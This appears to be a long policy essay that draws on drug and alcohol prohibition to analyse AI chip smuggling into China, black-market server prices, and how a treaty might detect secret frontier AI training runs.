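Legal products can become stronger too. Before 2000, the average strength of seized cannabis never exceeded 5 percent THC, its main intoxicating ingredient. Within a few years of legalisation, licensed shops were selling cannabis flower labelled at an average of more than 20 percent THC, and extracts close to 70 percent. Humphreys gives wine and cigarettes as further examples and argues that sellers make products stronger because it is profitable, whether or not the products are legal.

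The cannabis comparison is weaker than it looks because it compares laboratory tests of seized drugs with the labels on legal ones. It also skips the years between 2000 and the first legal shops, when growers were still under a ban. According to Henderson, Thornton's book showed that marijuana became more potent as enforcement increased. The later rise shows that potency can increase without a ban, but not that bans have no effect.

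### A narrower version

Few people now defend the iron law as Cowan wrote it. Beletsky calls it a useful rule of thumb and says "It is not an ironclad law." Humphreys replies that anything called an iron law has to hold everywhere, and Caulkins calls the idea "bogus". Reuter dislikes the name and finds the idea too simple, but thinks it describes something that happens in many markets.

Suppliers seem to have driven fentanyl's spread across North America. Reuter's reason for thinking so is that people tend to prefer what they are used to, and there was little apparent demand for fentanyl at first. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* reports that some users later came to want pure fentanyl.

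The argument holds up only in a limited form, which is that a ban gives sellers a reason to choose forms with more effect in less space when hiding and moving a product makes up much of its cost. This incentive explains why spirits gained on beer, and it was probably one of several reasons fentanyl replaced heroin. It does not imply that each increase in enforcement will make the product stronger, or that the final product will be pure, since dealers can dilute it after the risky part of the journey.

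## Why do illegal producers usually stay small?

Illegal producers usually stay small because a large operation is easier for the police to find, has more employees who might inform on it and is harder to finance. They therefore miss out on much of what legal firms save by growing. Large illegal plants do exist, mostly where officials protect them or the government has little control. This is relevant to AI because a data centre is a large fixed plant.

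### The risks of growing

Legal manufacturers often grow because big equipment costs less per unit of output. A vat that holds ten times as much beer needs only about 4.6 times as much metal, because its capacity grows with the cube of its width and its surface with the square. The economist Peter Reuter uses beer vats as an example in *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (National Institute of Justice, 1985), an essay on the same theory as his book *Disorganized Crime* (1983). He argues that if the United States banned beer again, large national breweries would be unlikely to keep making it.

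Illegal producers usually stay small partly because police can seize their equipment whenever they find it. Reuter expected this to matter most in industries that need a lot of fixed capital. Suppose a packing machine costs $100,000 and saves $5,000 a month in wages. A legal firm recovers the cost in 20 months and keeps saving for years. If police find the average illegal workshop after ten months, the machine saves only $50,000 before they seize it, so packing by hand is cheaper. Caulkins and Reuter gave this explanation for why cocaine is packed by hand.

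Hiring more workers also raises the risk that one of them will inform on the owner. Police usually let a minor figure go free in exchange for evidence against a more important one, so the owner of an illegal business has more to fear from his workers than they have from him. If each worker independently has a 2 percent chance of informing in a given year, the chance of at least one informer is about 10 percent in a firm with five workers and about 64 percent in a firm with fifty.

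Owners respond by limiting what workers know. In Reuter's example, a heroin wholesaler uses agents to recruit the people who dilute his drug. The wholesaler might tell his assistants to go to a certain café every Thursday evening, where they would get instructions for a deal that night. Even in bookmaking, where penalties were modest, colleagues of many years might not know each other's names. An owner can also pay high wages for loyalty or frighten workers into it. But frightened workers also want extra pay, because the owner may punish them for someone else's betrayal.

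Hidden work is also hard to supervise, and illegal firms employ many unreliable people. An undercover policeman who rose quickly through an illegal lottery said he was an outstanding performer simply because he turned up on time at the right place.

An illegal firm cannot go to court to enforce an agreement with a supplier. A legal firm that doubted its supplier might start making the goods itself, but an illegal firm that did so would bring more workers and equipment under one owner. Most illegal firms still buy from outsiders, which is also risky. For instance, marijuana importers hired independent pilots, so drug enforcement agencies set up undercover businesses that offered such services.

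Outside money is scarce for similar reasons. A bank can lend to an airline against planes the airline keeps flying, because a court will enforce the bank's claim if the airline stops paying. No court will enforce a loan to a drug laboratory. The borrower has no audited accounts, and the lender may never recover the money if the borrower dies or goes to prison. Lenders also can't tell careful criminals from reckless ones, so they charge all of them a high rate, and the careful ones decline to borrow. Most illegal firms therefore have to fund their growth from their own profits.

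Reuter thought the lack of credit was possibly the most important influence on how illegal markets are organised, but it matters less in some trades than in others. A successful heroin import could double a dealer's capital. At that rate, seven successful deals in a row would turn $10,000 into more than $1 million. An illegal lottery grew more slowly and had to keep perhaps six months of gross earnings in reserve.

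### Small firms behind famous names

The theory grew out of research in New York in the mid-1970s. Officials believed that the Mafia controlled the city's illegal bookmaking, lotteries and moneylending, but Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein found many small, often short-lived businesses. One group tried to fix prices in sports bookmaking but failed because it could not identify and coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could use.

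*The paradoxes of organized crime* (Paoli, 2002) reports that studies in several parts of the world found that some illegal suppliers were family businesses, but most were loose crews that formed and split up as opportunities arose. Even the Colombian cocaine "cartels" of Medellín and Cali were combinations of fairly small family firms that joined forces in the early 1980s to share the cost and risk of smuggling. Police often found shipments divided into small bundles, each marked with its owner's colour or sign. The Medellín coalition quickly fell apart after its leader, Pablo Escobar, died.

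Some criminal organisations are large and long-lasting, such as the Sicilian Cosa Nostra and the Japanese Yakuza. Paoli argues that illegal markets did not create them, since most are older than the modern drug trade. Initiation rituals, secrecy and the threat of violence hold them together by making betrayal less likely. But recruiting only relatives or people with a shared background makes it hard to bring in specialists, which is a serious handicap for a group that needs engineers.

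The New York cases are weak evidence about factories, because bookmakers and moneylenders need little equipment. Reuter's theory also predicts only that illegal firms will be smaller than legal ones would be, not how much smaller. Prohibition is a better test because Americans made illegal alcohol in plants of every size.

### Breweries under Prohibition

Brewing was already concentrated when Prohibition began. The number of American breweries had increased nearly two and a half times between 1860 and 1880, but by 1918 it had fallen almost back to its 1860 level, largely because stronger firms had absorbed weaker ones.

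A brewery is hard to hide, but a permit to make near beer let it operate openly. Permit holders brewed ordinary beer and then removed the alcohol, so they always had real beer in their tanks. Workers could fill near-beer kegs straight from a tank, with or without the owner's consent. Inspectors visited but did not stay. If the government revoked a permit, inspectors needed a search warrant to enter, and they could hardly get the evidence for one without going inside.

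Other illegal brewers had no permit. Some ran large "wildcat" breweries, often in plants that had supposedly closed or switched to other uses. Others worked in cellars beneath what looked like ordinary houses. These "alley" brewers could buy wort, the unfermented liquid that becomes beer, and only had to add yeast. Wort contained no alcohol, so the Volstead Act did not effectively control it. This meant that legal factories could do much of the work of making illegal beer.

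Large breweries also survived through political protection. The owners of one in Chicago included several aldermen and state legislators, a congressman and two gangsters, according to the Southwest Ledger's *Book Review* of a history of the city's gangs. The Spectator (1961) describes how the Chicago gang leader John Torrio ran breweries and distilleries with businessmen who kept their involvement secret. Police estimated his gang's liquor profits at $30 million a year or more, ten times the amount recorded in his office's account books.

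Officials outside Chicago were corrupt too. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) refers to conspiracies that sometimes involved the police and prosecutors of whole communities. Low pay probably made federal agents easier to bribe. In July 1920 nearly nine in ten earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year. By June 1930 the Prohibition service had made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for causes including bribery, extortion and theft. The commission warned that these were only the cases that had come to light.

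### Stills that paid for themselves

Stills were easier to hide than breweries, and spirits were easier to move than beer. Federal officers seized 2,375 stills in 1913, when moonshiners were mostly avoiding the tax on spirits. In 1929, federal officers seized 15,370 stills and about 1.14 million gallons of spirits, according to Bourbon Veach's *Wickersham Commission* (2025). That is about 74 gallons per still, if all the spirits came from them. State officers seized thousands more stills.

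These counts do not show that enforcement was working. The commission thought they might have risen only because production had, since at least as many stills seemed to be running at the end of any period as at the beginning.

Many of the new stills were large. Alongside tiny ones that made a few gallons, the commission found illegal plants with a capacity close to that of a pre-ban distillery. This does not fit a simple version of Reuter's theory, in which distillers would stick to small stills that they could abandon. But the illegal plants paid for themselves quickly, so an owner could afford to lose one and build another. In the earlier packing example, the machine would have been worth buying if it had saved $50,000 a month, because it would have recovered its cost in two months.

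The owners still faced the staffing problems that Reuter later described. They promised workers a lawyer if the police caught them, paid their fines, supported their families while they were in prison and rehired them afterwards. High profits covered these costs and the losses from seizures. Owners also moved their plants from place to place, which is much harder with a factory that needs special buildings or a large supply of power.

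The biggest alcohol plants remained legal because industry needed their product. By 1930, fewer than thirty companies held permits to make industrial alcohol, and they ran about fifty plants. The commission thought this concentration made the industry much easier to control. From 1928, the government also limited total production and gave each plant a share.

Officials knew where the plants were, but modern plants worked too fast and on too large a scale for the resident inspectors to measure output accurately, so the government relied heavily on the owners' honesty. More alcohol leaked out after it had left the distilleries, through separate denaturing plants and firms with permits to use it. Estimates of the amount diverted to drinkers in the year to June 1930 ranged from 9 million to 15 million gallons, several times the amount of spirits that officers seized in 1929.

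### Where large drug plants survive

Drug controls can also push production into larger plants abroad. In the 2000s, the United States tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors, which made small-scale production harder at home. Small American laboratories then lost market share to much larger ones in Mexico. American police could not reach the Mexican producers, and traffickers could bribe or threaten local officials.

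Weak government only partly explains where such production takes place, since many countries have weak governments and few dominate the drug trade. Reuter and Caulkins, in *Purity, price and production*, note that only Bolivia, Colombia and Peru produce cocaine for the illegal market, although farmers once grew coca commercially in Java, Taiwan and Bengal. They suggest that bribery may be cheaper on a large scale. If an official charges $50,000 to ignore 100 hectares of coca and no more to ignore 1,000, the bribe falls from $500 to $50 a hectare.

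Police corruption that protects one illegal operator and arrests its rivals works best when one authority controls the area. In 1950 only the city police enforced the gambling laws in New York, but by 1970 the FBI, the federal tax service and a state commission could investigate too. Arrested rivals would then have a reason to talk to another agency, and a larger protected firm was more likely to attract attention. Reuter therefore argued that corruption may keep illegal firms small when several agencies share enforcement.

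Armed groups can also take the place of a government. Insurgents in northern Burma have managed poppy growing and opium refining since the mid-1960s to pay for their wars. In Colombia, the FARC guerrillas taxed most coca producers 10 percent. Both groups had the power to shut down the trade, but the money gave them a reason to keep it running.

Remoteness offers less reliable protection. In 1984 Colombian police raided Tranquilandia, a group of large cocaine laboratories with their own airstrips deep in the jungle. The remote site let traffickers build on a scale that would have been reckless near a city, but with so much in one place, a single operation could shut it all down.

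State involvement went furthest in Syria, where people in the government took part in the drug trade. Under Bashar al-Assad, the country became a major producer of captagon, an amphetamine-type stimulant sold as pills. Businessmen and military officers close to Assad's family ran much of the trade. After his government fell in December 2024, the forces that replaced it found production equipment and large stocks of pills, some at military sites.

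A ban therefore most hinders production that needs expensive fixed plant and takes a long time to earn back its cost. Large plants can still operate illegally, as the big stills showed, and so can visible ones if they have a legal use. A government that shelters a plant removes most of the other obstacles, because the police leave the equipment alone, workers have nobody local to report it to, and public money can replace a bank loan.

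## What has enforcement done to black-market prices of AI chips?

The black-market price of Nvidia's best AI server in China rose about fivefold between late 2025 and December 2026, while its American price rose by about a tenth. During that time, the United States cracked down on smugglers, China blocked legal imports of another Nvidia chip, and Chinese demand for computing grew quickly. The crackdown probably caused much of the increase, but prices alone are not enough to determine its share.

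American export controls on chips are the closest existing case to a ban on frontier training, because they are meant to deny China the main input. They resemble controls on drug precursors more than a ban on a drug, since training AI remains legal in China.

### What the United States forbids

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance thresholds. Exporters need a licence to sell these chips to China, and the government rarely grants one. Companies still routinely sell China less advanced chips, according to Gerut (2026), *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. The offence is exporting restricted chips without a licence, and Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes the trade inside China as "just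 a market".

The US government has changed its limits several times. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the early rules, but in April 2025 the government required a licence for that too. It later allowed sales of the stronger H200. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to a congressional committee document cited in TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe*. Most of those chips never shipped, partly because Beijing told its customs officers to block the H200. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that Nvidia had legally sent some chips to China by September 2026, but under tight conditions.

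Until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre. BIS announced a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for export controls in 2027, which would double the workforce. The DEA's budget is about seven times as large, and BIS also has to police exports to Russia and other countries.

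### How servers reach China

Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Smugglers usually have a company in a third country buy the servers and then forward them to China. Bootleggers diverted industrial alcohol in much the same way.

The largest prosecution began on 19 March 2026, when US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and two others diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese buyers through a company in Southeast Asia. They allegedly moved serial numbers between machines with heat guns and showed auditors replica servers, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026). Liaw and one co-defendant have pleaded not guilty, and the third is a fugitive.

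Other cases are much smaller. In Florida, prosecutors say a sham property company sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Authorities stopped two further shipments, one containing ten supercomputers and the other 50 H200 chips. In another case, three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million by pretending the users were in Thailand, but a company's compliance checks stopped the purchase.

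Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026. They allege that the group bought Supermicro servers under the name of an approved user, with help from insiders at the Taiwanese offices of Nvidia and Supermicro, and shipped some of the servers through a company in Japan.

These cases give only a rough idea of how many chips smugglers move. At $550,000 for a server with eight chips, the $2.5 billion alleged in the Supermicro case would buy about 4,500 servers, or 36,000 chips. The estimate would be higher if the servers were cheaper models, and it excludes schemes the authorities have not discovered.

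Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that smugglers were getting the company's most advanced chips into China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public admission. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules.

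Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of diverting chips. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after the company seemed unwilling to let inspectors look inside some boxes at its data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang also told the senators about Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia has developed to help locate its chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

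### From 4 million yuan to 20 million

The B300 server contains eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the server's price in China had risen from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million. By mid-2026 it was more than 8 million, according to Financial Times interviews summarised in OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*.

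The steepest rise came afterwards. *倒卖B300* (财经杂志, 2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, found sellers in Shenzhen asking more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October. By early December the price had reached $3 million, or about 20 million yuan, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

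At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, those prices compare with American ones as follows:

| Date | Price in China | Price in the US | Chinese price ÷ US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.03 million) | $550,000 | 1.9 |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.18 million) | $400,000–550,000 | 2.1–2.9 |
| September 2026 | Over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | $550,000 | 4.0 |
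| 10 October 2026 | Over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | $550,000 | 4.5 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $550,000 | 5.5 |

The US price is uncertain. The Financial Times puts it at about $400,000 and Reuters at $550,000. At $400,000, the ratio in late 2025 would have been about 1.5. Some sellers ask for more than the table shows. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million in late November.

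Older and weaker chips became more expensive too. The price of servers with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming, rose from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in five months.

Traders quoted all of these prices, and many quotes never lead to a sale. Caijing followed a middleman who spent nearly two months in Shenzhen looking for a B300 without completing a deal. He waited one night outside a hotel where the owner of some servers was supposedly staying, and found forty or fifty other middlemen there. A prospective buyer sent him a fake bank statement.

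The price also depends on the promised delivery date. One contract from 8 September set a price of 10.3 million yuan for a server delivered in four to eight weeks, when servers available immediately cost more than 15 million. Buyers had good reason to pay extra for immediate delivery, because a seller who promised later delivery could profit by breaking the contract if prices rose. For example, if a seller agreed to deliver a server for 7 million yuan and the market price rose to 13 million before it arrived, the seller would make 3.9 million more by selling it to someone else, even after paying a 30 percent penalty of 2.1 million.

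### Crackdown, customs or demand?

Comparing Chinese and American prices helps separate these causes. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose 75 percent in China and 10 percent in the United States. Worldwide demand and more expensive components would have raised both prices, so most of the Chinese increase must have had causes specific to China.

The timing suggests that the crackdown was one cause of the price increase. Industry sources told Reuters that prices had been climbing since early 2026 but rose sharply once the black market came under pressure, and they linked the shortage to Liaw's prosecution in March. Taiwan and Malaysia then opened their own investigations, which closed routes traders had relied on.

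Chinese demand was growing fast as well. The AI developers MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba for its Qwen models, reported that usage in February and March was six or seven times as high as in December, measured in tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. If the price elasticity of demand for servers is −0.5, the typical figure for illegal drugs, halving the supply would quadruple the price. Doubling the amount that buyers want at every price, with supply unchanged, would also quadruple it. A fivefold price increase therefore doesn't show that smuggling fell.

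China's block on the H200 explains why black-market prices are high better than it explains why they rose. Washington approved 900,000 of the chips, about 25 times as many as the Supermicro case may have involved, so prices would probably be much lower if they had arrived. But hardly any H200s were entering China legally before the block either, so the block could have raised prices mainly by causing companies that were waiting for legal chips to turn to smuggled ones.

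The November rule on foreign data centres is a cleaner test of enforcement. Rents for B300s inside China rose by nearly 10 percent in about the two weeks after the rule, while American rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers outside China were also offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that served Chinese customers. A rule that shut Chinese customers out of foreign data centres would raise rents in China and lower them elsewhere, which a change in worldwide demand could not easily do. But two weeks is a short time, and server purchase prices in China had already been climbing for months.

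### Why chips did not follow cocaine

In late 2025 the ban seems to have added little to the price of a B300 server. The gap of about $90,000 between the Chinese and American prices had to cover transport, the smuggler's risk and possibly China's 13 percent value-added tax, which would come to $65,000 on a $500,000 server. Renting chips actually cost less in China than in the United States then, because smuggled supply was so abundant. By contrast, Miron estimates that illegal cocaine costs two to four times as much as it would if it were legal, though its price fell while the United States imprisoned more dealers.

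In Becker and colleagues' formula, illegal sellers can supply as much as buyers want at a constant cost, so the price rises only as much as the sellers' costs and risks do. That assumption fits cocaine fairly well over several years, since farmers can plant more coca and new dealers can replace those in prison, but it does not fit the B300. To explain the October price of $2.5 million by lost goods alone, smugglers would have to lose about 3.5 servers for every one they delivered. If they lost only one in ten, the punishment would have to be equivalent to a fine of about $17 million for each server lost, unless they were also spending enormous sums to avoid detection.

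More likely, there were too few servers and buyers bid up the price. Smugglers who still had a supplier could then earn far more than they needed to compensate them for the risk. These profits attracted many newcomers. Caijing met former restaurant owners, gold dealers and beauty salon owners who had gone into the B300 trade, but they had no servers and could only compete to introduce buyers to sellers. Arresting one of these brokers would affect the price no more than arresting a street drug dealer does.

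People who can get servers from a manufacturer are harder to replace than street dealers. They may also be easier to deter, because a company executive has more to lose from a conviction than a young dealer with few prospects for legal work. According to The Next Web, brokers and logistics companies learned from Liaw's arrest that the danger had increased. His case is therefore more like the closure of the two American precursor firms in 1995, when the price of methamphetamine tripled, than like years of street-corner arrests.

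But the chip evidence covers about one year, compared with two decades for cocaine. Cocaine prices sometimes spiked briefly before falling, and chip prices could fall as well if smugglers find new routes or Chinese factories produce more chips.

### Does it matter that so few firms make the chips?

Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in April 2026, and AMD had 4 percent. One company's decisions can therefore change the supply, unlike in the cocaine trade, which has no manufacturer that can refuse to supply suspicious customers. Several of Nvidia's decisions have changed the chip supply. It reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries after the November rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that it also required partners who rent out its chips to find at least 51 percent of their customers outside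 China. Buyers of B300 servers need Nvidia's approval, and an order of eight or more leads to a site visit.

Nvidia's control over supply also helps explain why smugglers cannot simply outbid legal buyers, even though a profit of almost $2 million per server would let them offer far more than the American price. Nvidia has more demand than it can meet and chooses its customers, so a smuggler needs both money and a buyer that the company trusts.

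Still, the small number of makers cannot by itself explain why prices rose, because Nvidia already dominated the market in late 2025, when B300s cost little more in China than in the United States. Since then, governments and Nvidia have become stricter with buyers. Nvidia also profits from sales to companies that divert its chips, at least until someone catches them. It now says it gives no service or support for smuggled systems, but its chief executive denied until December that they existed.

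More than eight months after Liaw's arrest, B300 prices were still near their peak. In the 1995 shortage, methamphetamine returned to its old price within four months, probably because traffickers found other chemical suppliers. The chip shortage has lasted longer, perhaps because there are few makers and policing is strict.

### What Chinese companies used instead

Some smugglers moved their purchases to Europe. TechSpot reports that people in the trade say they buy chips in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark and send them through Hong Kong. This route has less capacity and is less reliable than the old Southeast Asian one, which could carry large servers for training AI. It carries mostly single chips, which buyers have to build into working systems.

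Companies that couldn't afford a server tried to rent one. In April, renting a B300 server cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rate, about three years' rent would equal the purchase price at the time, 7 million yuan. Renting also kept banned hardware off a company's books, which reduced its exposure to American sanctions.

Chinese developers could also rent chips abroad, which was lawful until November. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, described reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A control on shipments alone could not stop this, because the chips never entered China.

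Buyers were willing to pay three times the earlier price for the A100, an older chip. Resellers in Shenzhen said in December that they had no B300s left and were directing customers to the H200, the H100 and the A100. Some buyers also adapted gaming cards to run AI models. Chinese companies ordered around two million RTX Pro 5500s, which American rules allow Nvidia to export, but a data centre executive told the Financial Times that Nvidia was unlikely to ship them.

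China's own chips are the substitute most likely to last. Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR in March 2026, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese suppliers, encouraged by Beijing, which discourages purchases from Nvidia. But in mid-2026 Huawei was making only a limited number of these chips, and its software was well behind Nvidia's. Huang argued, Semafor reported, that China could use more of its less efficient chips because it has plenty of green energy to run them. High prices for smuggled servers make using Chinese chips more attractive, so the controls may help build a supplier that Washington cannot regulate.

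### Smuggled chips in a legal industry

AI development is legal in both the United States and China, so a company that gets hold of a smuggled server can put it in an ordinary data centre, hire engineers to run it and sell the results. Reuters says Chinese companies want B300s largely to run models for paying customers, which helps explain why they will spend $3 million on one. If AI development were illegal in both countries, a private developer would have to hide the data centre and would find it harder to earn that money back. We therefore can't infer from today's prices what an underground developer would pay.

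The prices also don't measure how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. Usage of several Chinese models grew six- or sevenfold while servers became scarcer, although TechSpot reports that developers still lack the processors to train large models. A company that stops buying B300s may be training less, or it may have rented chips in Malaysia or switched to Huawei chips.

Smugglers also depend on diverting servers from the large legal market outside China. An international agreement that stopped the production of advanced chips, or registered every large cluster, would shrink that supply. But China would have to enforce the agreement against its own companies, and the Chinese government currently opposes the American controls.

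## Would a ban put secret frontier training out of reach?

A ban would make secret frontier training too expensive for start-ups and not worth the risk for most large companies, but a determined state could still afford it. The barrier would weaken over time as better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit research as well as training.

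### What 1,000 smuggled servers would cost

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 servers with eight chips each. At the legal price of $500,000 per server, they would cost $500 million. On a black market at twice that price, roughly what sellers in China were asking in April 2026, they would cost $1 billion. If the authorities have a 30 percent chance of finding and seizing the servers, the developer must buy an average of 1.43 sets (1 ÷ 0.7) for each one it keeps, which raises the expected cost to about $1.43 billion.

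Becker and colleagues' formula can add concealment and punishment. If hiding the servers costs $0.2 billion and the punishment is equivalent to a $1 billion fine, the expected cost is:

$1.2 billion ÷ 0.7 + (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × $1 billion ≈ $2.14 billion

That is more than four times the legal price. At the December 2026 price of about $3 million per server, the servers and the risk of seizure alone would cost about $4.3 billion.

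These prices come from a country where AI development is legal, so prices under a worldwide ban could be higher or lower.

The servers would be enough for a very large training run. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 20,000 H100s for two years. An eight-chip B200 server, from the generation just before the B300, equals about 18 H100s, so 1,000 of them would provide 18,000 H100-equivalents. In two years they could perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. They would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day.

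A price four times the legal level would not end the trade in a drug such as cocaine, because users can buy less. An AI developer cannot cut back as easily, because with 100 servers instead of 1,000, the same training run would take 20 years. Parshall calculates that under a ban of this kind, no run longer than about two years is worth starting, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it.

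### Start-ups and the loss of legal finance

A start-up would have to raise $1.43 billion without telling most investors what the money was for. Today AI companies openly raise far more than that. In November 2026 Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering, a record, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reports that the banks handling the sale also used their option to buy another 147 million shares. At $83 a share, that brought the total to about $93.5 billion.

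At $500,000 each, $81 billion would buy 162,000 eight-chip servers. Investors gave Anthropic that money because they expect it to build better models and sell them openly, and because they can check its accounts and sell their shares. A ban would end this funding for frontier training. Like other illegal firms, a secret developer would have to grow from its own profits. It would have no profits until it finished training, whereas the large stills of the 1920s paid for themselves quickly.

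Under a ban, companies would still have the money they had already raised and the chips they already owned. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The 8,000 chips in the example are less than 1 percent of that million, so a violator might not need the black market.

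### Large companies have more to lose

A company that had just raised $81 billion could pay $1.43 billion easily. It would be more worried about getting caught. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of arms inspections, in which a rational violator goes ahead only if:

chance of getting caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Suppose a secret model would be worth $100 billion to a company after costs, and getting caught would destroy a business worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. Breaking the law would then be profitable on average only if the chance of getting caught were below about 5 percent. If the ban had already wiped out nine-tenths of the company's value, it would have less to lose, and the break-even chance would rise to about 36 percent.

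A private company would also probably gain little from training in secret. It could not advertise the model or sell access to it openly, and customers might wonder where a sudden improvement had come from. Thousands of employees would have a reason to report the project, especially if governments paid them to. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

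### States can pay and protect themselves

Most of these obstacles don't apply to a government. It can pay $2 billion from its defence budget, it does not need to sell the model, and its own police will not raid the site. Foreign governments might still intercept chip shipments, but a state that already has chips does not need to import them. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects as one of the main ways their agreement might fail. In 2025 they thought that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build some as they recognised how superintelligence could affect their power.

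Supporters of a ban reply that a government that understood the danger would have nothing to gain from breaking it. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, another entry on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. It accepts that a reckless state might go ahead if its leaders saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. It says other powers must be ready to use military force in such cases, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

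If a state's leaders believe the gain is negative, no penalty is needed to stop them. If they believe it is enormous, even a heavy penalty may not be enough under Parshall's formula. For example, if the gain is ten times the penalty, a rational state would go ahead unless it had at least a 91 percent chance of getting caught. A ban's effect on states therefore depends much more on what their leaders believe about AI, and on whether other states can find a secret project, than on the price of a server.

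### How large a hidden data centre can inspectors find?

Inspectors can find large data centres much more easily than small ones, because large ones use a lot of power and need distinctive buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compared what satellites, aircraft, power records and informants could achieve at different sizes:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | If nobody hides it | If someone does |
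|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Inspectors could not rule it out |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Much harder to find | Physical methods probably fail |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Physical methods fail | Physical methods fail |

The 1,000 servers in the example would use about 18 MW if they stood together, so analysts would probably spot them in satellite images unless they were deliberately hidden. But the 10 MW boundary rests on a single analysis of satellite images, which identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, a tiny sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites, and that their estimates for deliberately hidden ones are very uncertain.

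Parshall is more optimistic about finding small sites, at least where power companies cooperate. Electricity companies already look for unusual loads, and drug prohibition provides one of the best examples. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts, roughly as much as sixteen H100s with their cooling. The utility BC Hydro compared the power flowing into parts of the grid with the power its customers were paying for, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

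Some sites would remain invisible in the power data, so inspectors would also have to visit buildings. Parshall estimates how many random visits a year the United States would need for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site of a secret project within two years:

| Size of the secret training run | Visits needed per year |
|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 270 to 800 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 2,600 to 6,700 |
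| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 24,000 to 40,000 |

Larger runs need fewer visits because a developer would have to spread them over more small sites, and finding any one site exposes the project. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. The draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the smallest run in the table, and Parshall accepts that inspectors might miss even a run of 10²⁵. The estimates also assume that governments can trust the power records, but they could not trust those from a rival state that was running the project itself.

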